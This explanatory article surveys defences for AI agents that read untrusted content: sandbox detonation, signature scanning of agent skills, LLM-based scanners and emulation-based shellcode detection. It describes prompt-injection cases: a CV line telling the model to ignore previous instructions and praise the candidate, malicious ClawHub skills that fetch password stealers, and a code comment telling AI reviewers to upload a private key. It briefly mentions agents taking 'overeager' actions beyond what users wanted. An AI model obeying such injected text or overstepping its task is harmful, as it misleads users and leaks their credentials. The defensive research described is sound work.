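# Screening untrusted content in a sandbox before an AI agent acts on it

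## What it means to test content before an agent acts on it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Much of what it reads and runs is untrusted content, which neither its user nor its operator wrote, such as web pages, program code, add-ons and incoming mail. Some of it is hostile, and screening in a sandbox is one defence. The defender first runs the content in an isolated environment that holds nothing of value, or lets a copy of the agent read it there, and watches what happens. The content goes on to the real agent only if the behaviour matches what the defender expected.

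Organisations had long been opening suspicious email attachments in sandboxes before AI agents existed, and the method carries over fairly directly to code that an agent runs. Text is harder to test this way because it does nothing until a model reads it.

### What an agent takes in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an agent by a loop in which software prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model selected), and puts the result into the model's next prompt. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that a person checks in far less often than the agent acts. So whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step, usually without a person checking it.

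Browsing is the most familiar way for untrusted content to reach an agent. Agents that browse include systems that click through pages, chatbots with a search feature, and small custom programs that extract product data from online shops. Coding agents also run repository tests, packages from public registries, and scripts that the model has just written. Agents can also take in add-ons such as skills, which are installable folders of plain-language instructions, scripts and other files that give an agent a new ability. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format's introduction in late 2025, most of them unvetted contributions from the public. A skill runs with the agent's privileges. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers planted over 300 malicious skills on one marketplace. These skills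 contained instructions to fetch and run a supposed installation prerequisite, which was actually a program for stealing passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, concludes in *How we contain Claude across products* that any outside resource is both a code-execution risk and a channel for steering the model. The usual software audit (reading the source, pinning the version, checking signatures) addresses only the first risk. For example, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a README file containing malicious instructions into the model's context.

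### Instructions hidden in data

In that kind of steering, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in untrusted content so that an agent reading it follows them. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion tools. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a harmless example. An employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. Somewhere after the education and work history, the CV contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. If the model obeys, the employer receives the candidate's own claim presented as the model's assessment.

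The employer set a legitimate task, the agent consulted a legitimate document, and no software malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority, because the outside source has no right to direct the agent but its text does so anyway. According to NIST, the technical cause is that language models combine the channels for data and instructions. The employer's request and the candidate's sentence reach the model as one stream of text.

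Injections of this kind are already on the public web, though they are rare and mostly crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Not all were criminal, since many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers off their content. The study also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized such pages. Compliance with the injected instructions was highest, at 8%, when smaller models read plain text, and fell to roughly 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

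Those figures probably make the models look better than they are, because the search relied on 3,963 known phrasings and would have missed any injection worded differently. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes a bad request look reasonable. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If defenders cannot rely on the model to ignore hostile text, they have to catch that text beforehand or limit what it can cause.

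### Reading content and running it

Static analysis means judging content by reading it. Its simplest form is signature scanning, a search for patterns seen in earlier attacks. For example, one skill scanner that Ji and colleagues examined has a rule that fires when a download command and a web address appear on the same line. More elaborate tools parse the structure of a program or use a language model to judge the whole package.

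Reading content takes few resources and works at scale, but it leaves two questions unanswered, which *SkillSentry* (2026) calls reachability and causality. A scanner may find a suspicious passage without establishing whether the program would ever reach it. It may also find a sensitive operation that the advertised task requires, such as a backup tool reading the user's files.

MITRE's *Dynamic Analysis*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, describes dynamic analysis as executing or opening a file in a synthetic environment, or sandbox, to find out whether the file is malicious or exploits another program, such as a document reader. The entry lists "malware detonation" as a synonym, detonation being the usual term for deliberately running something suspicious to see what it does. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a restricted, controlled execution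 environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resource it is not authorised to use. An emulator, which is software that imitates a processor or a whole machine, gives the analyst a closer view because the analyst can stop the program at any step and inspect its memory.

Running content in a sandbox is useful because an attacker can disguise a program's code more easily than its behavior. The attacker can rewrite the program, encode it, or make it polymorphic, so that every stored copy looks different. But a program that steals a password still has to read the password and send it somewhere, and a monitor can record both actions.

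NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies select their safeguards, officially defines the older practice in control SC-44, "Detonation Chambers". The control requires an organisation to use a detonation chamber capability in the systems or locations it specifies. The accompanying discussion explains that these chambers, also called dynamic execution environments, let an organisation open email attachments, run suspicious applications and follow web links in isolation. NIST distinguishes them from deception nets, where defenders keep an intruder busy among decoys and study him for a long time. A detonation chamber should "quickly identify malicious code" and prevent it from spreading to the environments where users work, or at least make that spread less likely.

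SC-44 therefore describes a quick check for code. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, in *NIST 800-53 SC-44*, matches the control to 22 entries in a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Most are phishing, malicious links and files, or rogue templates and add-ins for office software, and none is text that misleads a machine reader. NIST is adapting its controls to AI systems in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. In October 2026, the project's page still listed agents under proposed use cases. The NIST (2026) outline for the series schedules the final volumes, including the one on agents, for 2027, if resources allow.

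Researchers meanwhile extended detonation from attachments to add-ons. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) traces this work back to Hulk, which exercised 48,332 browser extensions in 2014, and SkillExplorer, which ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Both systems had to prompt the add-ons, because an add-on shows its behaviour only when something triggers it, and text depends on a trigger entirely. Hulk fed each extension made-up web pages that adapted to whatever the extension was looking for. SkillExplorer addressed each skill in synthetic everyday language, then compared the data the skill asked for with its declared policy.

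### Code acts through a processor, text through a model

A processor executes code, but a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A monitor outside the program can log these calls however the program is written. To test code, the defender needs the code, a machine to run it on, input to start it, and a log of its system calls.

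The sentence in the CV has an effect only when a model acts on it. It makes no system calls of its own, so its effects appear only in what the agent does next, such as which tool it calls, which file it opens or what it recommends. To test text, the defender therefore needs an agent and a task for it to do. The defender also needs a comparison, because it is impossible to tell from an action alone what caused it. For example, an agent that sends an email after reading a web page may be doing what its user asked.

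The defender can make the comparison by replay, which means rerunning an agent's step on recorded inputs with one input changed and no real side effects. In the hiring case, the defender would run the assessment once with the original CV and once with the suspect sentence removed. Because models vary from run to run, both versions should be run several times. If the recommendation consistently differs between them, the sentence is the likely cause.

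Suppose the CV arrives as a PDF. Opening it in a detonation chamber would show whether the file exploits the PDF reader, for example by starting an unexpected process. The chamber would not detect the injected sentence, so a clean result would be correct about exploits but would not rule out an injection. A replay on the extracted text would catch the sentence but miss the exploit.

Agent skills mix text and code. Ji and colleagues describe skills in which a plain-language directive sends the agent to a bundled script that smuggles data out. Running only the script leaves out the directive, and showing a model only the directive reveals just that it tells the agent to run a script. Their tool, SkillDetonate, runs an agent with the complete skill in a sandbox and looks for harm at the boundary with the operating system. This works for text as well as code, provided the harm ends in suspicious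 system calls, such as a read of a password file followed by an upload. It doesn't work for a dishonest hiring recommendation, which leaves the machine through the same calls as an honest one.

### Before installation, on arrival, before an action

Content can be tested at three points in an agent's work. The earliest is before installation, when the defender has the package and time to examine it. Anthropic recommends that any tool from outside its own reviewed directory first be run at this stage on fake data, where a malicious tool can do little damage. The result applies only to the version tested. A tool hosted on someone else's server can change its behaviour after approval, and it may later fetch web pages that did not exist during the test.

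Content also has to be tested before any of it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings, and it would run on the machine of anyone who opened the project before they had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

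Content can next be tested after a tool returns a page, email or file and before the model sees it. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a sister product for office work, tool calls pass through proxies that can use a small, fast model to inspect the results. A trial run of the agent on the new page would happen at the same point. Either check slows every step. Anthropic accepts the delay because there may be no later sign of trouble. If a poisoned result steers the agent into leaking data, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

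The last chance to check is just before the agent acts. By then the agent has read everything, and any effect the text had on it will show in a specific proposed action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude Code's auto mode checks at this point, using a classifier that approves or blocks commands in the user's place. However, a harmful action can look ordinary when it is checked in isolation.

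Unlike all of these, containment limits what an agent can reach or do, whatever the agent has read. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a proposed code change with a comment telling AI reviewers to upload a private login key to an outside website. A boundary around the file system keeps the agent from reading the key, and a boundary around the network blocks the upload. Neither boundary depends on judging the comment malicious, and both would work just as well if the agent attempted the same action by mistake, without being told to.

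The word "sandbox" is used for both testing and containment, which causes some confusion. In testing, the sandbox is a separate environment for examining content before the agent acts on it, and the resulting verdict may be wrong. In containment, the agent does its everyday work inside the sandbox, whose boundaries may be set in the wrong place.

### Detection, false alarms and successful attacks

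Two rates describe a test that sorts content into malicious and harmless. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so judging a test requires both rates.

Ji and colleagues report 97% detection at a 2% false-positive rate for SkillDetonate, on a benchmark of 150 malicious skills. In use, the share of alarms that are correct would depend on how common malicious skills are. Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 skills and 100 are malicious. At the reported rates, the test would catch 97 and miss 3. It would also flag 198 of the 9,900 harmless skills, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct, and someone would have to review the rest.

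It also matters what a test is designed to detect. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent goes beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocks commands about 0.4% of the time. The 17% figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop an attacker.

An agent's attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which it does what the attacker wanted, with whatever defences are switched on. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7, and 5–6% once an attacker has had 100 attempts and can adapt along the way.

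Multiplying a screen's miss rate by the rate at which the agent obeys injections can underestimate how often attacks succeed. If the screen misses 10% of injections and the agent obeys 8% of those it reads, the product is 0.8%. This figure assumes that the injections the screen misses are no more persuasive than the others. An attacker who can test drafts against both will keep the wording that passes the screen and persuades the agent, so the true rate will be higher.

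## Signature scanning and what obfuscation does to it

Some scanner signatures match only one exact file, while others match any program with a certain structure. Looser signatures match more variants of an attack but also more harmless content.

### From file hashes to syntax trees

Suppose a defender wants to find every copy of a harmless one-line script that prints the word TEST. The narrowest signature is a hash, a short code the scanner computes from all the bytes in a file. With SHA-256, the usual function for this, two different files practically never share a hash. The scanner looks the hash up in a list, which is quick even when the list has millions of entries. A match means the file is identical to one that somebody has judged, so the result is wrong only if that judgement was wrong. However, adding a single space to the script gives it a completely different hash.

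VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, offers a plug-in for AI agents. The plug-in can block a file only if the service has already flagged its exact hash. It automatically uploads compiled programs for analysis, but never scripts or plain text, so it wouldn't block a malicious script that nobody had reported.

A byte-string signature matches any file that contains a given sequence, such as TEST. It still works if someone adds a space elsewhere in the file, and a scanner can search for thousands of strings in one pass. It also matches harmless files, such as an exam timetable with TEST in the heading, so analysts choose long strings that are unlikely to occur by chance. A regular expression allows parts of the string to vary, so it could match TEST followed by any number, or a download command followed by any web address.

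YARA is a rule language that malware analysts use to share signatures, and its rules can combine several strings with conditions. A YARA rule for the script could require both the word TEST and a print command in a file smaller than one kilobyte, which would exclude the timetable. A syntax-tree rule matches the structure of the program, which the scanner parses much as an interpreter would. It can match any call that passes TEST to the print function, whatever the spacing, comments or line breaks. Syntax-tree rules need a parser for each programming language and don't work on ordinary prose.

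None of these methods needs an isolated machine or a language model. The same file and rules always give the same verdict, and most matches point to a line that a person can check.

### One marker in 256 stored forms

Obfuscation means disguising content without changing its effect. Suppose the script stores its marker in encoded form and decodes it just before printing. The encoding adds a number, the key, to the numerical code of each letter, so a key of 1 turns TEST into UFTU. A one-byte key has 256 possible values, including 0, which leaves the word unchanged. The script can therefore store the marker in 256 different forms and still print TEST every time, but a string search for TEST finds only the unchanged form.

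The defender needs only one signature to cover all 256 encoded forms of "TEST", because the key shifts every letter by the same amount and the distances between neighbouring letters don't change. E is 15 places before T, S is 14 after E, and the final T is one after S. The signature matches these distances. YARA has a built-in option for a similar one-byte encoding.

A longer key removes the regularity. If each of the four letters gets its own key byte, there are 256⁴ keys, or about 4.3 billion. Every possible four-byte sequence is then the stored form of TEST under one of those keys. A signature that covered all of these sequences would match any file of at least four bytes, including practically every harmless file.

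### Encrypted, polymorphic and metamorphic programs

Packing means storing the working part of a program in encoded form and restoring it when the program runs. A processor can't run encoded instructions, so a packed program has to carry a decoder. In simple encrypted malware, the key changes from copy to copy but the decoder doesn't, so antivirus companies can write a signature for the decoder.

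Polymorphic malware also varies the decoder, but decoding still restores the same program in memory. An emulator can let a scanner inspect memory after decoding, when one signature is again enough.

Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code each time it copies itself, instead of depending on an encoded part. It uses different instructions to get the same result, just as a program can double a number by multiplying it by two or by adding it to itself. Successive copies may share no string useful as a signature, on disk or in memory, but they still carry out the same theft or damage.

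Scanners can also look for obfuscation itself. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner for agent skills, rates the execution of encoded code as high severity. But honest developers also pack programs, to make downloads smaller or to protect their source code, so packing alone is weak evidence of an attack.

### Judging text by its meaning

A reworded instruction needs no decoder, because a language model can read it directly. If an instruction has five phrases and each can be worded ten ways, there are 100,000 ways to write it. A list of fixed phrases covers only a fraction of them.

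Defenders therefore also ask language models to judge whether content is malicious, or train smaller classifiers on examples of injections and harmless text. Both methods are more general than fixed patterns and can recognise new wording, because they respond to meaning, or at least to features that many injections share.

Language-model judges still assess only how a skill looks, because their only input is the stored content. If a skill tells the agent to download a helper program, the judge can check the instruction but not the helper. Whoever controls the download address can also replace the helper after the scan. Encoded material is similarly hidden unless the judge decodes it. Because the judge is a language model, hostile text in the skill may also manipulate it into giving a favourable verdict. NVIDIA has added protections against this to SkillSpector's prompt.

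### ClawHavoc and the marketplace's response

The ClawHavoc campaign took place on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's machine and can execute commands there. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) reports that Koi Research audited 2,857 skills and found 341 that were malicious, and later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Other companies' counts differ widely. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites one of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills and another of 1,184 malicious uploads. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, but such an issue can be a careless mistake rather than an attack.

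VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines skills from a ClawHub account that had published 314, all malicious. One was presented as a source of Yahoo Finance data. No antivirus engine flagged the package, because it contained almost no code. Its instructions required the user to download and run a program during set-up. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive. On a Mac, an encoded script fetched a file that then fetched a version of Atomic Stealer, a known program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

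Many of VirusTotal's engines recognised the downloaded programs when they scanned them directly, including 16 that flagged the Mac file. The signatures already existed, but the package on the marketplace didn't contain the malware they matched. VirusTotal's language-model tool, Code Insight, did flag the package, because it read the set-up instructions and identified a common way of delivering malware.

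OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub computes a SHA-256 hash for each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, it uploads the whole package for Code Insight to analyse. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills every day.

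The daily scan is necessary because skills change. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on another registry, skills.sh, where attackers published harmless copies of existing skills. After many people had installed them, the attackers added instructions to steal login keys and cloud credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though many may have come from the same users.

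OpenClaw's maintainers called the VirusTotal scan "not a silver bullet" and warned that a cleverly concealed prompt injection could get through. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* argues that the software can't catch targeted prompt injections. That claim is probably too strong, since other scanners that use language models caught most injections in MalSkillBench.

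ClawHub has since added more checks. By April 2026, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), it was running regular expressions on code, searching the main instruction file for five types of injection, asking a language model for an assessment, and sending the package to VirusTotal. At the end of May, according to Koc and colleagues, it was using a language model to weigh the results from VirusTotal, a set of static rules and SkillSpector, and give a single verdict.

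The three scanners rarely agreed. Of 67,453 skills, all three flagged only 468, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged about three-quarters of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub judged suspicious. ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model, so they don't establish which scanner was right, but they show that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal's antivirus engines look mainly for malicious files, and only about 10% of the skills included any code files. SkillSpector also examines a skill's instructions and the capabilities it requests. ClawHub judged 38% of the marketplace suspicious, which makes that label a poor guide for deciding what to install.

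### SkillSpector's rules and blind spots

SkillSpector's documentation lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, and NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* gives a newer count of 68 in 17. The patterns include regular expressions for suspicious phrases and commands, syntax-tree rules for risky function calls, and YARA rules for known malware and hidden cryptocurrency miners. Some rules use taint tracking, which labels sensitive data and tracks where it goes. SkillSpector does this by reading the code, for example to find a path from a stored password to a network request.

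Each finding adds points to a risk score out of 100. A critical finding adds 50, and NVIDIA multiplies the score by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A single call to Python's exec function, which runs text as code, therefore results in a score of 65 and the advice "do not install". Some harmless programs use exec, so NVIDIA offers an optional second stage in which a language model uses the context to remove false alarms. NVIDIA reports that about 87% of the remaining alarms are correct.

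NVIDIA also says that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English, and that it can't read text in images or analyse compiled or encrypted code. It never runs the skill, so it can't observe what a downloaded program does.

VirusTotal has expanded its work on skills. Its Code Insight had analysed 3,016 OpenClaw skills by early February 2026, and the third part of the company's series on malicious skills, in October, covered 35,878 agent skills. A companion article, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, 2026), covers concealment.

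### MalSkillBench

Measuring how many malicious skills a scanner misses requires a set of skills known to be malicious. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944, along with 4,000 harmless ones. They took 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214 by adding known types of attack to copies of legitimate skills.

The researchers admitted a generated skill only after it misbehaved in a sandbox. They installed each candidate in OpenCode, a coding agent, and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, they recorded the agent's text and the system calls of every program it started. Each candidate came with a list of expected effects, such as a connection to a particular address. It passed if a fixed rule found one of these effects in the record, or if a second language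 model judged with at least 70% confidence that one had occurred. Candidates that failed went back to the generator for up to three revisions. Two researchers later checked 300 of the admitted skills and agreed with every label.

Of the candidates with malicious code, 94.5% passed verification, compared with 91.9% of attacks split between code and instructions and 75.8% of pure prompt injections. Malicious code was easier to confirm because it left file, process and network events, with a median of seven matching events per sample. For prompt injections, the researchers had to rely on the agent's text, mostly as interpreted by the second model. They also counted an injection as verified if the agent noticed and refused it, so the share of injections that the agent obeyed may be considerably lower than 75.8%.

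Concealment made injections less reliable. When the whole skill served as cover for the injection, 89.7% passed, compared with 62.5% when the instruction was hidden in comments, invisible characters or similar places. Hiding text from a reviewer may also hide it from the agent. Packing a program doesn't create this problem, because the decoder restores the program exactly.

Guo and colleagues then tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. The table shows seven of these, with false-positive rates calculated from the number of harmless skills each flagged.

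| Scanner | Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
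| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The three best detectors all use a language model and flag many harmless skills. Legitimate skills also install helper programs, run commands and request access tokens, so the detector has to determine whether the advertised task justifies these actions. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, a detector with Sentry's rates would catch 98 malicious skills and flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

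Guo and colleagues' detailed results don't support the claim in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection. Sentry's full scanner found 97.6% of the prompt injections. Other scanners did much worse. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate fell from 99.2% on malicious code to 74.8% on prompt injection, and the rate for Cisco's static scanner fell from 46.9% to 18.7%.

VirusTotal's detection rate depends heavily on the sample. It detected 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 from ClawHub. Most of those 703 told the agent or user to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware this way, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials by other means. Its tiny false-positive rate is probably an underestimate, because the harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's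 own screening, which already used VirusTotal, so few that it would flag remained.

Guo and colleagues tested six general defences against prompt injection, and none could replace a skill scanner. Three flagged more than 85% of the harmless skills, and the other three missed most of the malicious ones. Combining them with scanners for ordinary software packages didn't help, because neither kind of tool checks whether a skill's code and instructions fit its advertised task.

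The comparison included no tool that detects malicious skills by running them. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners built to stop* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which disguising malicious skills got most of them past static scanners, while SkillDetonate's detection rate stayed steady.

### Where scanning remains useful

Scanning works well against attackers who reuse their material, as the two accounts behind most of the ClawHub samples did. Once an analyst or a sandbox has identified one malicious skill, a marketplace can block every identical copy with a quick hash comparison. Daily rescans check skills that passed earlier against new signatures.

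Scanners also find faults that involve no attacker, such as a password left in a file or an outdated software library with a known weakness. To find such libraries, SkillSpector checks the ones a skill uses against a public database. NVIDIA advises publishers to hold back a release with any critical or high-severity finding until they have fixed the fault or formally accepted the risk.

Static scanning has an advantage over running a program because it can detect harmful code that doesn't run during the test. If a program takes a harmful step only on a certain date, a test on any other day won't trigger it, but a static rule can match the code if it isn't obfuscated.

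A marketplace can also use broad scanners to decide which skills to test first in a sandbox. An automated sandbox could work through the 2,300 false alarms in the example above, which would take people a long time to review. But if the marketplace sent only flagged skills to the sandbox, a skill disguised well enough to get past the scanner would avoid the sandbox too.

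## Running suspicious code in an emulator

Encoding hides a program from a signature scan only until the program runs, so a defender can let it decode itself in an emulator and then scan the result. Antivirus companies call this method generic decryption because one emulator can handle many different encodings. *Evolution of Computer Virus Concealment and Anti-Virus Techniques* (Rad, Masrom and Ibrahim, 2011) dates the first encrypted virus, Cascade, to 1988.

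### Reading a program after it decodes itself

With a key of 1, the script from the last section stores its marker TEST as UFTU. The emulator copies the script into emulated memory, a block of data it controls, and carries out the instructions one at a time. The script's decoder subtracts 1 from each letter in turn and writes the result back, so the four bytes change from UFTU to TFTU, TETU, TESU and finally TEST. A scanner that then searches the emulated memory finds the marker.

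This also works if each letter has its own key byte. For example, keys of 3, 1, 4 and 1 turn TEST into WFWU. The defender doesn't have to work out the keys, because the script contains and applies them. After four subtractions, the memory contains TEST again, so one signature covers every stored form.

*Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (Vemparala, Di Troia and colleagues, 2019) explains that scanners treat real polymorphic malware in the same way. According to Rad and colleagues, enough emulation exposes even the most complicated polymorphic viruses, but a scanner can't determine in advance how much is enough. It can search memory at regular intervals, or wait until the program jumps to instructions that the program wrote during the run, which usually means that a layer of decoding has finished. The scanner also has to limit how many instructions it emulates, because some programs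 run indefinitely, and it will miss a virus that decodes itself after that limit.

Searching memory still requires a signature for the decoded program. The defender can instead watch for the decoding itself, which can catch an attack nobody has seen before. In the example, the script reads four of its own bytes and overwrites them with different ones. Decoding is weak evidence that a program file is malicious, since honest developers also pack their software, but much stronger evidence when it occurs in data that shouldn't contain a program, such as a request to a web server.

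### Treating network requests as code

Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos (2006), in *Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation*, describe a detector that runs suspicious code in an emulator. It looks for requests that exploit a memory bug in a server to make its processor run machine code inside the request. Researchers call this code shellcode because it typically opens a command shell for the attacker. Attackers had started to make their shellcode polymorphic.

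Some earlier detectors translated the bytes of a request into instructions and examined them without running them. Code that modifies itself can easily mislead this kind of analysis. In one example, the stored decryptor seems to run straight from start to finish, although decryption needs a loop. When it runs, the decryptor adds 224 to a byte with the value 2, which makes 226, the processor's code for a loop instruction. Because that instruction appears only during execution, an emulator can follow the loop, but a detector that only examines the stored bytes will miss it.

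The detector collects what clients send to a server, up to 64 KB per stream, and tries to run it on an emulated 32-bit Intel processor. Shellcode could begin at any byte, so the detector starts a separate run from each one, or 65,536 runs for a full 64 KB. If it started only at the first byte, the emulator might stop in the ordinary part of the request before reaching the shellcode, or it might miss the instruction that sets the decryptor's counter, and the decryption would then fail.

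Almost any data can be read as code on these processors, since 248 of the 256 possible byte values can begin an instruction. But accidental code rarely runs for long. The emulator ends a run when it reaches an illegal instruction or one that only the operating system may use, and random data contains plenty of both. It also stops at a jump to memory with unknown contents, or after a fixed number of instructions (the team favours 2,048).

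To save time, the emulator keeps every instruction it has decoded, since runs that start at different bytes often overlap. It also skips any stretch of fewer than 50 bytes before a zero byte. Many servers handle a request as a text string, and a zero byte ends a string in the C programming language, so working shellcode normally can't contain one.

The detector needs no operating system, because a decryptor only does calculations on memory. The decrypted payload would open files or network connections, and running that part accurately would take a complete virtual machine, but the detector can flag the code before the payload runs.

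### Choosing the alarm rule

The team's first idea was to count how many different places in the request the code reads, because a decryptor has to read the encrypted payload. The emulator puts each request at a random address in 4 GB of memory and fills most of the processor's registers (small storage slots) with random values. This made accidental reads from the request rare, but a few accidental loops still read hundreds of bytes.

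The team therefore added a condition based on how injected code finds its payload. The code needs its own memory address to do this, but that address isn't known in advance. On 32-bit Intel processors, the code usually gets it by executing one of a few instructions that save the program's current position, and then reading the saved value. Under the final rule, the detector raises an alarm if, in a single run, the code saves its position, reads it back, and then reads from at least 19 different places in the request.

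The threshold of 19 comes from two measurements. The team first generated two million streams of random bytes (61 GB). When the rule didn't require the code to read back its saved position, 81 streams made seven or more reads, and one made 416. With that requirement, no stream made more than six. Shellcode makes many more, because even the simplest decryptors they tested decode four bytes at a time and so need 32 reads for a 128-byte payload. Any threshold from 7 to 31 would separate the two groups, and 19 is in the middle. The marker TEST would cause only four reads, too few to raise an alarm, but even 128 bytes is small for working shellcode.

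The team also examined about 2.67 million real streams from two Greek institutions. None made more than five reads, even under a looser version of the rule, so none would have caused a false alarm. The emulator correctly decrypted 1,000 samples from each of ten publicly available encoding tools. The team then attacked an unpatched Windows XP machine with three exploits, pairing each exploit with each of the ten tools, and the detector caught every attack. Because they had used the same tools to set the threshold, this result is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a new one.

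Full decryption sometimes took more than 10,000 instructions, but all the decryptors reached 19 reads within about 300 instructions, so the detector didn't have to wait for them to finish. Polychronakis and colleagues measured throughput on a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 PC and published it only as a chart, with a scale that ends at 160 megabits per second. On Windows file-sharing traffic, throughput fell as they raised the instruction limit, because some accidental loops always ran up to it. With a limit of 2,048 instructions, 2.65% to 4.08% of these streams reached it, compared with 0.12% of web requests. Web requests slowed the detector because they are mostly plain text without zero bytes, so it couldn't skip anything.

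### What happened to network-level emulation

These measurements are old, and even in 2006 the team had doubts about the method. In the conference version of the paper, also called *Network-Level Polymorphic Shellcode Detection Using Emulation*, they wrote that attackers could evade such detectors, including their own, fairly easily and with no apparent drawback.

A follow-up by Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, *Emulation-based Detection of Non-self-contained Polymorphic Shellcode*, describes two encoders that do so. One produces shellcode that takes its address from a register that already holds it when the attack begins, so the code never has to save its position. The other hides the payload in the numbers used by arithmetic instructions and builds the decoded program elsewhere in memory, so it doesn't read its own bytes as data. To run such code correctly, the team made the emulator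 start every run with all eight general-purpose registers pointing to the first byte. They also wrote a new alarm rule. They report modest throughput and no false positives, and ran the revised detector on a production network for seven months.

In slides on a later paper by the same team, Li reports more than 1.2 million attacks detected in over 20 months. This total can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the detector couldn't count the attacks it missed.

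On 64-bit processors, code can refer to data by its distance from the current instruction, so shellcode no longer has to save its position and read it back. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a detector that only monitors the network can't read it. The team suggested moving the emulator to a proxy that decrypts the traffic, or to the server itself. A screen between an AI agent and its tools also receives web pages and files after decryption.

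### Code that never decodes itself

Metamorphic code has no encoded part, so running it doesn't uncover a fixed program that a scanner could recognise. One rewritten copy of the example script might print T, E, S and T with four separate commands. Another might print TE and then ST, and a third might calculate the code of each letter and send it straight to the screen. None of these copies ever needs to hold the whole word in memory, so a second signature scan could easily miss them. But they all print TEST, which a defender can see by recording the output.

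A virus that rewrites its code only in simple ways can still be caught by a signature. Regswap, an early metamorphic virus, kept its instructions but varied the registers they used. Rad and colleagues note that scanners could find it with a signature that ignored certain bytes. This becomes much harder if the virus also replaces instructions, reorders them and adds useless ones.

The 2006 detector missed metamorphic shellcode, and even undisguised shellcode, because it detected only decryption. *Comprehensive Shellcode Detection using Runtime Heuristics* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2010) presents a successor called Gene, which looks for operations that Windows shellcode can hardly avoid. To download a file or start a program, shellcode normally calls functions in Windows' own libraries, and it first has to locate one of them, kernel32.dll, in memory. Most ordinary programs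 don't need to search for it, because Windows fills in the addresses when it loads them.

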